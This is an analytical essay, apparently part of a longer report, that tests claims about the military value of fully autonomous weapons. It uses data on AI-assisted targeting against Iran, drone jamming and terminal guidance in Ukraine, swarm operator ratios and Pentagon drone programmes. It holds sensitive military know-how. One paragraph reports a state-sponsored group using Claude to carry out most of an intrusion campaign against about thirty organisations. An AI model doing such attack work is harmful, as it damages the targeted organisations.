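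Officially, people made every decision. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* also found that people in both countries' forces approve each target, except in extreme cases such as air defence. There may have been other exceptions, since AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* cites analysts who say that autonomous weapons also took part in American attacks on Iran.

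If the official account is broadly right, human approval is compatible with a very high tempo. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Spending five minutes approving each would take 83 hours of work a day, which ten or eleven officers could do in eight-hour shifts. Two hours of careful review per target would take 250 officers, which is a lot of people but possible for the American military.

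However, the number of strikes doesn't measure how carefully people checked the targets. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, an Israeli officer who used an AI system to pick out people to attack in Gaza described spending 20 seconds on each and having "zero value as a human". If approvals in Iran were like that, the campaign would be poor evidence that real human control can keep up.

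The first day was also unusual. American forces were working through a list of targets Central Command had long kept, so people had chosen many of them before the war. A sworn Pentagon declaration, reported in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, put the total at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If about 1,000 of those came on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 each. By the Pentagon's count, reported in Breaking Defense, the 38-day air campaign covered 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

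CSIS suggests several reasons for the slower pace. Early on, commanders were probably saving scarce long-range missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. After the tenth day, when the rate settled at 300 to 500 targets, aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list was probably running out too, and staff needed time to identify new targets, confirm that they were what they seemed and plan the attacks. Taking away the final approval would not have repaired an aircraft or built a missile. (Aircraft without crews would need less rest, but a person could still choose their targets.)

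Confirming new targets is the one delay on the list that full autonomy might shorten a lot. Defense One (2026), a defence news outlet, warned in March that the push for faster AI threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. If a machine took over all of that work, it could save hours per target instead of seconds. This seems to be the best argument for the strategists' claim in a campaign like Iran. But software can gather the evidence and flag old entries while a person still decides, which would save much of the same time. Rushing validation is also risky, because it is the check that apparently failed before the strike on a school in Minab.

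How much Maven itself added is unclear. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper as calling the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. The Economist reports that the Americans flew around 1,300 attack sorties on the first day of serious fighting in both 1991 and 2003, though with much larger forces. The tenfold figure therefore can't mean that earlier American forces could make only a tenth as many attacks.

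It makes more sense as a claim about staff work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By Amdahl's law, automating all of the gathering would make them about 33 times faster, while automating only the analysis would make them 3 per cent faster. Automating the gathering would therefore provide most of the benefit and still leave every decision to people.

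Approval time matters even less for strikes planned in advance. Planners typically assign aircraft to targets two days ahead, according to The Economist, and a 30-second approval is about 0.02 per cent of that time. The same 30 seconds could matter much more for a mobile missile launcher that appears for five minutes. The daily totals mix both kinds of target, so a proper test would need separate time-stamped records for mobile targets.

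The tempo didn't win the war either. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region almost nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. One war can't settle whether speed wins wars, but a force that struck 1,000 targets in a day and still didn't get a decisive result seems unlikely to have gained much from a slightly faster approval step.

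### Cyber operations

A cyber attack has almost no travel time, since a signal can reach the other side of the world in a fraction of a second. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that software agents can also copy themselves and strike without fuel, ammunition or maintenance. If the rest of an operation takes two seconds, a 30-second human approval takes up 94 per cent of the total time, and removing it makes the operation sixteen times faster. The time saved matters most in defence, where half a minute may be enough for an intruder to steal a password and move to another machine. Automatic blocking is already routine in cyber defence, as automatic response is in missile defence.

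Attackers are often in less of a hurry. Dubber and Lazar imagine an AI agent that breaks into an election commission's network, hides there and wipes the voter records eight days before the vote. A person could approve the final step at any point while the agent waits. They found that AI could already help with every stage of an attack, but was weakest at carrying out the final mission without people. In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military agent.

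Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Even if each decision took ten minutes, six would add only an hour, which makes little difference to a spying operation that runs for days.

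## Measuring the gain when communications are jammed

A remote operator needs a working radio link and a few seconds to choose a target. If the enemy jams the link, the operator cannot see the target or approve the attack, no matter how quickly they could have decided. Jamming is therefore a better argument for full autonomy than speed, at least for drones over a battlefield. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides jam constantly.

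### How jamming cuts the link

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera feed and flies it straight into the target. This takes two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which can stop the drone from responding to commands or the pilot from seeing where it is going.

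A small portable jammer can overpower a much bigger transmitter, but only when the jammer is close to the drone, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 250 metres from it. The jammer is 40 times closer, so at equal transmitting power its signal reaches the drone 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's.

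Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russian portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. Larger, generator-powered jammers cover much wider areas. A drone enters a portable jammer's range only in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot has usually already seen the target. A wide-area jammer can cut the link before the pilot has found a target.

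The best record of how often this happens comes from a single drone team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) counted the results of his team's flights during his six months as a volunteer in the Donbas. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting his figures from 100.

| Result | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
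| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target but didn't explode | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else, such as crashes and flat batteries | up to 10% |

Radio trouble ended about 37 per cent of the flights, and the drone succeeded in about two thirds of the rest. So with a perfect link and nothing else changed, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 per cent. That is a large gain, but well short of the tripling or quadrupling that people often credit to AI guidance.

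Hills and buildings also block the signal, and FPV drones tend to lose contact as they drop towards the ground. Jajcay's colleagues sometimes flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped that momentum would carry it the rest of the way.

### Lock, track, steer

With terminal guidance, the pilot relies on software to steer the drone into the target instead of hoping it will hit. The pilot first finds the target on the video and locks on to it. With a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target, such as a lorry. The module consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100.

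The software then tracks the lorry by finding it again in each new picture, even as it turns or looks larger. In The Fourth Law's version, a neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline while a separate program steers the drone. If the lorry moves left in the picture, the drone turns left, and it keeps correcting its course until it hits. The camera and computer are on board, so none of this requires a radio link or satellite navigation.

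The pilot has to lock on before the drone reaches the jammer's bubble. In early 2025 the software typically flew only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, Bondar told Breaking Defense (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*). That is usually enough against a bubble 300 metres wide, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses in 11 seconds. By November a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex was locking on from two or three kilometres away, according to the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025).

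Some systems also help with jamming that starts earlier in the flight. The VGI-9, one of the most widely used in Ukraine, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. A pilot who runs into interference can switch it on, wait for the drone to leave the jammed area, and then look for a target. This simple function makes what would have been a permanent loss of contact temporary, so the pilot still chooses the target.

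Tracking fails when the target blends into its surroundings. It also isn't very precise, so the VGI-9 can hit a tank but can't reliably hit the thin armour that a good pilot would aim for.

### The CSIS hit rates

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Ukrainian forces could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. In the systems CSIS studied, the software took over once the operator had confirmed the target, so the whole improvement came with a human still choosing the target. These are probably the most quoted numbers in the debate, and people sometimes wrongly cite them as evidence for fully autonomous weapons.

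The figures are also less reliable than they appear. Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the numbers. Their agreement is some evidence, but they work together and read the same claims, and the manufacturers were selling the product. Nobody randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar targets, so units may well have saved the guided ones for clear days and lone vehicles.

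The gain from guidance also depends on the success rate without it. CSIS reports that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. If we take the middle of each range, guidance makes an ordinary mission six times as likely to succeed and a skilled pilot's mission about twice as likely. Jajcay's team already had a success rate of 43 per cent without guidance.

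It is also unclear which flights the 70 to 80 per cent figure covers. If it excludes drones that lost contact before the pilot could lock on, it measures how well the software finishes an attack rather than how often missions succeed. It would also omit the flights that matter most for estimating the value of full autonomy.

### The pilots' objection

Some pilots doubt that AI guidance outperforms them. In *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, Euromaidan Press summarised an article in which Michael, a commander from the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, described testing the technology "a couple of times" with inconclusive results. It could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background, a condition especially hard to meet in summer. Developers claimed an 80 per cent hit rate, but Michael said a skilled pilot with good, properly configured equipment could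 match it.

Michael may be right about the best pilots on good days, although his figure is well above the 30 to 50 per cent that other operators gave CSIS. But skill doesn't help once the pilot loses the video feed. Mex told Reuters that his unit could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without the guidance: "Absolutely no way." The two men were probably describing different conditions, with the link mostly holding for Michael but not for Mex.

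Skilled pilots are scarce too. Jajcay thought training a really proficient one could take months, whereas CSIS found soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less. So the software may help an army a great deal even if it helps its best pilots little. This doesn't affect the case for full autonomy, since a human picks the target whether the pilot or the software flies the last kilometre.

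Newer figures don't settle the argument. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), an article in Small Wars Journal, puts the usual effectiveness of FPV drones at 20 to 50 per cent, with large differences between units. But against heavily modified armoured vehicles, data from Ukrainian special forces showed an average of 10 to 15 drones per vehicle, or only 7 to 10 per cent effectiveness per drone. Russian crews carried shotguns to shoot the drones down and had added rubber layers and metal screens to their vehicles, and terminal guidance can't do much for a drone that hits a screen.

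The article treats an attack as a series of stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each. Using partly guessed inputs, it estimates that an FPV drone disables an armoured vehicle half the time if the enemy has no countermeasures, and 19 per cent of the time if the vehicle has extra protection and support from jammers and other defences. Overcoming jamming improves the odds at only one stage, so an army whose drones mostly fail at another stage will gain less than it expects.

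Axe (2026) is more enthusiastic, arguing in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that AI guidance, which spread widely among FPV drones from 2025, has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. The growing use of these drones is consistent with his claim, but it is weak evidence of how often they hit their targets.

### Keeping the human on a cable

The simplest answer to jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries commands and video. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, dates the first documented Russian use to March 2024. Ukrainian forces copied it within about a week. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact, even inside a basement.

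Fibre-optic drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and Molloy reports later cases of 40 to 50. But the spool of cable is heavy, so the drone can carry less explosive. The cable can also snag on trees, and Russian pilots in the woods of Kursk had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. Jajcay adds that these drones can't easily circle or double back, and that in 2025 one with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model.

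Fibre-optic drones also make radio drones more useful. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single fibre-optic drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the ordinary FPV drones followed. A relay drone hovering between pilot and target can strengthen the signal, and many drones now switch frequencies faster than a jammer can follow. Each of these measures improves the piloted drones that full autonomy has to outperform.

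### Molniya, Hornet and V2U

Both sides rely on software for longer flights, and three drones illustrate how much they delegate to it. The Russian Molniya is a crude foam and plywood aircraft that originally cost about $300. Bondar (2026) explains in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the operator locks on to a target and the drone continues on its own if the link breaks. The software follows a moving patch that contrasts with the background and can't distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the operator has to judge what to attack. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniyas in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets, which are much more expensive.

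The Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply lorries, is harder to classify. It costs $6,000 and has a range of more than 100 kilometres. Videos in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a 2026 France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana, show a red square settling on a lorry before the drone dives, but not whether a person or the software placed it there. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, told France 24 that the Hornet could select a target by itself without a link to its pilot, but that the precise role of AI was unclear. The manufacturer declined to comment and the Ukrainian army didn't reply.

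Ukraine's stated position, according to Hunder, is that a human must make any decision to strike. If crews follow it, the Hornet works like a more sophisticated Molniya, but if Barros is right and crews let the drone make that decision whenever the link drops, it is a fully autonomous weapon on those flights. A Russian Telegram channel credits the Hornet with a success rate above 80 per cent. The channel has little reason to exaggerate the success of an enemy weapon, but it can't know how many Hornets took off and were lost.

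The evidence of full autonomy is much stronger for Russia's V2U. It carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres and runs image recognition on an onboard Nvidia computer. Examples that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could at least sometimes reach them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so nobody could have approved a target during the flight and there was no control signal to jam.

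Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, based on its missing modem, its software and its behaviour in the air, such as searching for targets in groups. The missing modem alone doesn't prove that the drone chose its target, since a weapon flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either, but the case as a whole seems fairly strong. However, Bondar gives no hit rate for the V2U. We can therefore infer from the war's clearest example of full autonomy that Russia thought it worth trying, but almost nothing about how well it works.

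Ukrainian practice looked more conservative. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew drones manually until software took over near the target. Valle judged that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. In September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) also reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

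### What an early loss of contact costs

Under jamming, full autonomy helps only on flights that lose contact before the operator designates a target. A short calculation shows how large that advantage could be.

Suppose a drone hits 75 per cent of the time once it has a valid target. Suppose also that a machine searching alone finds a valid target 60 per cent as often as a human with a working link. If *q* is the share of flights that lose the link before designation, then

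Success with human choice = (1 − q) × 75%

Success with full autonomy = (1 − q) × 75% + q × 60% × 75%

The second formula assumes that a human chooses the target whenever the link works and the drone takes over when it doesn't. Such a drone counts as fully autonomous because it can select and attack a target by itself. The last column of the table shows a drone with no radio, like the later V2Us, which must always search without human help.

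| Link lost before designation | Human choice | Machine takes over if the link fails | No radio at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 20% | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| 40% | 45% | 63% | 45% |
| 80% | 15% | 51% | 45% |

The gain from full autonomy depends heavily on how often the link fails early. If it fails early in 20 per cent of flights, full autonomy raises success modestly, from 60 to 69 per cent. A force that keeps human choice could match that by launching 15 per cent more drones. If the link fails early in 80 per cent of flights, full autonomy raises success from 15 to 51 per cent, and matching that would take 3.4 times as many drones.

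Removing the radio is worthwhile only if the link fails early more than 40 per cent of the time. Below that rate, the drone loses more by giving up the human's better ability to identify targets than it gains by being immune to jamming. Russia's decision to remove the modems suggests that its engineers expected the link to fail early more often than that, or that they wanted a simpler drone, or perhaps that the modems were helping Ukraine to detect it.

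The result also depends on how often the machine finds valid targets, which is the least certain number here. At 20 per cent early link loss, a machine that found them 90 per cent as often as a human would raise success to 73.5 per cent, while one that found them only 20 per cent as often would raise it to 63 per cent. The table counts every unsuccessful flight as a simple miss, although some of those drones could hit a civilian car.

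At short range, a human can also choose the target through a fibre-optic cable, which is a better option than radio. If the cable snags or breaks on one flight in five, a fibre-optic drone with the same 75 per cent hit rate succeeds 60 per cent of the time however heavy the jamming, compared with 51 per cent for full autonomy at 80 per cent early link loss. Full autonomy therefore offers the large gain in the bottom row only where a cable is impractical, such as on a 100-kilometre flight or in dense woodland.

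Targets that don't move need no link for designation. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres wide before they can reach oil refineries deep inside Russia. Some navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps. A person picked the refinery days earlier, so *q* is zero by definition, and the drone only has to reach and hit it. The Lyutyi, one of the most successful of these drones, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach when CSIS studied it, though. Full autonomy under jamming is useful mainly against targets that move or that nobody has found before launch.

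### How often the link fails too early

The marginal advantage depends most on how often the link fails before a human can mark a target, and hardly anyone has published that number. According to the article that Euromaidan Press summarised, jamming brings down "at least half" of FPV drones before they reach the target. Some of those losses must have come in the last few hundred metres, where terminal guidance would have been enough.

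Jajcay's figures give a rough upper limit for one team. Radio trouble ended about 37 per cent of its flights, so early link loss can't have ended more than that. Under the table's assumptions, full autonomy would have added at most 17 percentage points. If only a quarter of the radio losses came before the pilot could have locked on, the gain would have been about four points.

But Jajcay's count leaves out missions that never took off. He says that including those his team had to turn down would cut the success rate from 43 per cent to between 20 and 30. This implies that the team declined between 30 and 53 of every 100 requests because of bad weather, faulty drones or interference. Ukrainian jammers could ground the team for hours, when a drone without a radio could have flown. Even if radio problems had caused every refusal and every radio loss in flight had come early, *q* would have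 been between 56 and 71 per cent of requests. The true share must have been lower, since fog and broken parts ground autonomous drones too.

So the 80 per cent case looks too pessimistic for that team in the winter of 2024–25, though it could be realistic elsewhere. Jajcay's drones used old analogue radios that were easy to jam, but they flew only about ten kilometres, and jamming or hills are more likely to break the link on longer flights.

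France 24 examined 13 Hornet videos and found that nine showed strikes more than 80 kilometres behind the front. The drone destroys itself on impact, so the pictures must have reached a Ukrainian receiver while it was still flying. On those flights, the link worked deep in Russian-held territory, and a human could probably have chosen the target. But flights that lost contact early would have left no video to post, so the videos can't show how often that happened.

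Drone units could measure the share without new technology. For each mission, including cancelled ones, they would record when the video feed failed and whether the pilot had already marked a target. They would need separate totals for short and long flights, and for targets known before launch and those found in flight. Ukraine and Russia may already have such records, but both have good reason to keep them secret, because the enemy could use the totals to learn where its jamming works best.

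## Counting the operators saved

Even with a perfect radio link, if each drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones at once as it has pilots. Supporters of full autonomy say that it removes this limit. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* presents the usual version of their case. It reports that human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, while AI could control hundreds.

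But most of that gain may come from automating the flying, which an army can do while a person still approves each strike.

### Lanchester's square law

During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers can matter so much in battle. Suppose one side has *A* units, each of which destroys *a* enemy units an hour, and the other side has *B* units, each of which destroys *b*. Then

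Side A's losses per hour = b × B

Side B's losses per hour = a × A

The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant throughout the fight. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side that starts with the higher value of quality times the square of its numbers. Doubling the quality of each unit doubles a force's strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples it, because a bigger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

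The law assumes that every unit can reach every enemy unit, aims at a particular one, and switches to another as soon as it destroys the first. It also assumes that the units' quality stays constant and no reinforcements arrive.

Now take an army with 1,000 operators and 4,000 drones, facing 3,000 enemy drones of the same quality.

| Arrangement | Drones in the air | Relative strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
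| One operator per drone | 1,000 | 1 | Loses, with about 2,830 enemy drones left |
| One operator per four drones, approving each strike | 4,000 | 16 | Wins, with about 2,650 drones left |
| Full autonomy | 4,000 | 16 | Wins, with about 2,650 drones left |

Letting each person handle four drones turns a heavy defeat into a clear victory. Removing human approval of strikes would then free the 1,000 operators for other work, which has some value. But the army has no more drones to launch, so the force in the air would be no stronger unless the operators had been too slow to approve all the strikes.

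The sixteenfold gain is optimistic. If operators who divide their attention between four drones get only half as much out of each, the gain falls to eightfold. The square law also fits many real drones badly, because it makes more sense for machines that survive to shoot again. An FPV drone blows itself up, so it can destroy at most one target, and 4,000 of them should do roughly four times as much damage as 1,000.

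Large numbers of one-way drones can still have a disproportionate effect if they overwhelm the defences. If the defenders can shoot down 800 drones in a wave, 200 get through from a wave of 1,000 and 3,200 from a wave of 4,000. Quadrupling the wave therefore also gives a sixteenfold gain, but only because of the figures chosen. Overwhelming the defences this way doesn't require full autonomy either.

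### When approvals become the limit

The number of drones that one person can supervise depends on how often each drone needs a decision:

Drones per operator = approvals an operator can handle per hour / approvals a drone needs per hour

Suppose an operator spends half of each hour on approvals and the other half on routes, batteries and lost drones. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the operator can handle 60 an hour. If each drone finds one possible target an hour, that is enough for 60 drones. The army with 1,000 operators would need 60,000 drones in the air before approvals held it back.

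The operator must also spend time rejecting false alarms. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that targeting software could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. The table shows how many drones one operator can supervise under different assumptions.

| Possible targets per drone per hour | 30 seconds per check | 2 minutes per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 15 |
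| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.75 |

If each drone finds five possible targets an hour and each check takes two minutes, the 1,000 operators can keep up with only 3,000 drones. Full autonomy would let the army use the other 1,000 drones as well, which under the square law would make it 78 per cent stronger. But full autonomy helps most when the drones find many real targets and few false ones. If four out of five possible targets are puddles, a machine acting alone would attack the puddles, so the army needs the slow human check.

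Average workloads also don't show how long targets wait for approval, and these delays can become a disadvantage well before the operators run out of hours. If possible targets turn up at random and some take longer to check than others, standard queueing theory predicts that an operator who is busy half the time will keep each one waiting, on average, for about as long as one check takes. If the operator is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is nine times as long, or four and a half minutes for 30-second checks. A drone may run out of battery or be shot down in that time.

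Waves of drones are harder still. DARPA's OFFSET programme ultimately aimed to let a single pilot steer 250 drones, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. If all 250 found a target at once, approving them one by one at 30 seconds each would take just over two hours, much longer than a small quadcopter can usually fly. At that ratio, full autonomy would have an advantage over a lone operator.

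An army could reduce the problem by sharing the queue among more people. It could also approve targets in groups, which the American directive permits for semi-autonomous weapons, so that an operator could send twenty drones against a column of twenty lorries with one decision.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) called human-in-the-loop oversight "a mathematical impossibility" with thousands of drones in use at once. That is true only if very few people are available. Approving 4,000 strikes at 30 seconds each would take one officer about 33 hours, which is too long, but 1,000 operators sharing the work could finish in two minutes.

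The same goes for Euromaidan Press's comparison between 700 autonomous interceptors and 700 human pilots. If software flies the interceptors and each one needs only two orders, at two seconds per order, ten people could give all the orders in under five minutes.

### Swarms in Ukraine

Actual ratios of drones to operators are much lower than any of these. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that most cheap drones still need an operator each, and that outside Ukraine several people usually run a single drone. It recommends that one person supervise many drones, with software handling navigation and coordination while the person sets their tasks and still authorises their attacks.

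The best-known attempt to do this in combat uses software from the company Swarmer. The software links drones into a swarm that shares information and divides up a job. Ukrainian forces first used it for laying mines, and later for attacks on Russian soldiers and equipment. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reported that they usually flew three drones at a time and sometimes as many as eight. It also reported tests with 25 drones and plans for a test with 100.

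Firstpost reported that the software cut the operators needed for a mission from nine to three. For a typical mission with three drones, that is a drop from three operators per drone to one. If the same three operators could manage eight drones, each would handle an average of 2.7. This saving is useful but far short of one person managing hundreds of drones.

A human still chooses the target for Swarmer's drones. Serhii Kupriienko, the company's chief executive, said that operators "set the target and the drones do the rest", according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The drones decide among themselves which one strikes first, and change roles if one fails. Kupriienko also told Defense One that a swarm could largely fly itself, so ordinary soldiers might run missions without a highly trained pilot. That would save training time as well as people, and an army could make both savings while humans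 still chose the targets.

Reports disagree on how common these swarms are. Euromaidan Press counted over a hundred missions by mid-2025, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that some outlets described the technology as still in testing and others wrote of isolated cases. Ukrainska Pravda reported that swarm drones cost more, so the same budget buys fewer, and that at one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. By spring 2026 Swarmer's stated goal was to replace all drone operators, but Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found nobody willing to predict when that might happen.

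Ukraine has reportedly tested full autonomy in combat at least once. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the test in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). In 2024, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to attack everything they found in a given area. They killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The drones had no video feed or any other link, as AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports, so nobody could have approved the targets.

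If the account is accurate, ten drones needed no operators once they were in the air. But it comes from a manufacturer, two years after the event, and the published reports don't compare the result with piloted drones on the same stretch of front. Two deaths from ten drones is not obviously better than what good pilots achieve, although the drones may also have hit other things. The company hasn't repeated the test, and Ukraine's rules forbid full autonomy at the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed. He is also building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, which would save nearly all the piloting while still leaving the decision to a person.

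Assaults by ground robots are weaker evidence for full autonomy. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that an unmanned operation isn't necessarily autonomous. CSIS found that people drove the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation near Lyptsi in December 2024.

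A remotely driven robot keeps a soldier out of danger, which may well be the best reason to use one, but it still needs a driver. An assault with one driver per robot could require more people than an infantry attack. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, about 240 a day. If people drove most of these robots, as at Lyptsi, an army can evidently use robots on a large scale long before they choose their own targets.

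### Replicator and its successors

The United States has spent the most on trying to gain an advantage through numbers. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. It cost about $1 billion over two years. Even if that money had bought 5,000 systems, they would have averaged $200,000 each, including software and integration, which is much more than a Ukrainian-style FPV drone costs.

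The programme seems to have missed its deadline. The exact number fielded is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that it was apparently only in the hundreds by August 2025, and several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) a similar account. Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, are more positive in their history of the programme, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). They say that it was on track when they left office in January 2025, and cite a former official who said that by June hundreds had arrived and thousands more were on contract. They can't say whether it met the goal on time.

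DroneXL (2025), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that steering failed on one unmanned boat, which drifted off, and that target-recognition software failed on others during drills. Defense One reports that the drones were too expensive and slow to build, and that the Pentagon never obtained software able to command large swarms of different types. Hicks and Sherman put more weight on funding problems, since Congress passed one annual budget six months late and never passed the next.

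None of these accounts lists human approval as a cause. With a few hundred drones, the Pentagon could have given each one its own operator. The missing swarm software would have mattered with thousands of drones, but an army needs that software whether or not a person approves the strikes.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which focuses more on larger, longer-range attack drones. The group had $225.9 million for 2026, and the White House then requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare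 Command*).

A separate programme, Drone Dominance, plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of its latest competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). These wouldn't require 60,000 pilots, because one pilot can fly many expendable drones, one after another. An army needs only enough operators for the drones in the air at one time, which may be a small fraction of the stockpile.

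### Pilots are only part of the crew

Someone also has to charge a drone's batteries, fit the explosive, carry the drone to a launch site, repair it and decide where to send it. Older military drones can need 150 to 200 people each, according to RUSI, including pilots, targeting staff and several maintenance crews. If three of 150 people approve targets, removing them cuts the staff by 2 per cent.

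Small drones need far fewer people, but the same distinction applies. The table uses invented figures for an army that keeps 4,000 small drones in use.

| Job | One pilot per drone | One operator per four drones | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying or approving targets | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Arming and launching | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Repairs and updates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planning | 200 | 200 | 200 |
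| Total | 7,200 | 4,200 | 3,200 |

Automating the flying frees 3,000 people and leaves 4,200. Full autonomy frees another 1,000, or 24 per cent of those who remain. If the army could retrain those 1,000 for the other jobs and buy more drones, the 4,200 people could run 5,250 drones instead of 4,000. That is a real gain for a country short of soldiers, such as Ukraine.

The table may overstate how much labor full autonomy saves. Planners would have to define in advance where each drone may search for targets and what it may attack, which an operator could otherwise do during the flight. Drones also need new software, sensors or radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, according to experts quoted by RUSI, and target-recognition software needs a steady supply of fresh training data. Hegseth announced new military career paths for specialists in autonomous systems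 along with the new command, so the Pentagon clearly still expects to need people.

Forecasts of robots replacing soldiers have a poor record. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned war, cites a British analyst's 2017 prediction that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. The American military had about 1.28 million people on active duty in 2024, and the Pentagon's Replicator program was still delivering drones in the hundreds. The essay argues that Western armies are relying on an untested assumption that machines will make up for shrinking troop numbers, and that a major war would still require large numbers of people.

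Better software for supervising drones would shrink the extra saving further. If one operator could handle twenty drones instead of four, the army in the table would need only 200 operators and 3,400 people in all. Full autonomy would then cut that total by 6 per cent.

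## Subtracting the cost of machine errors

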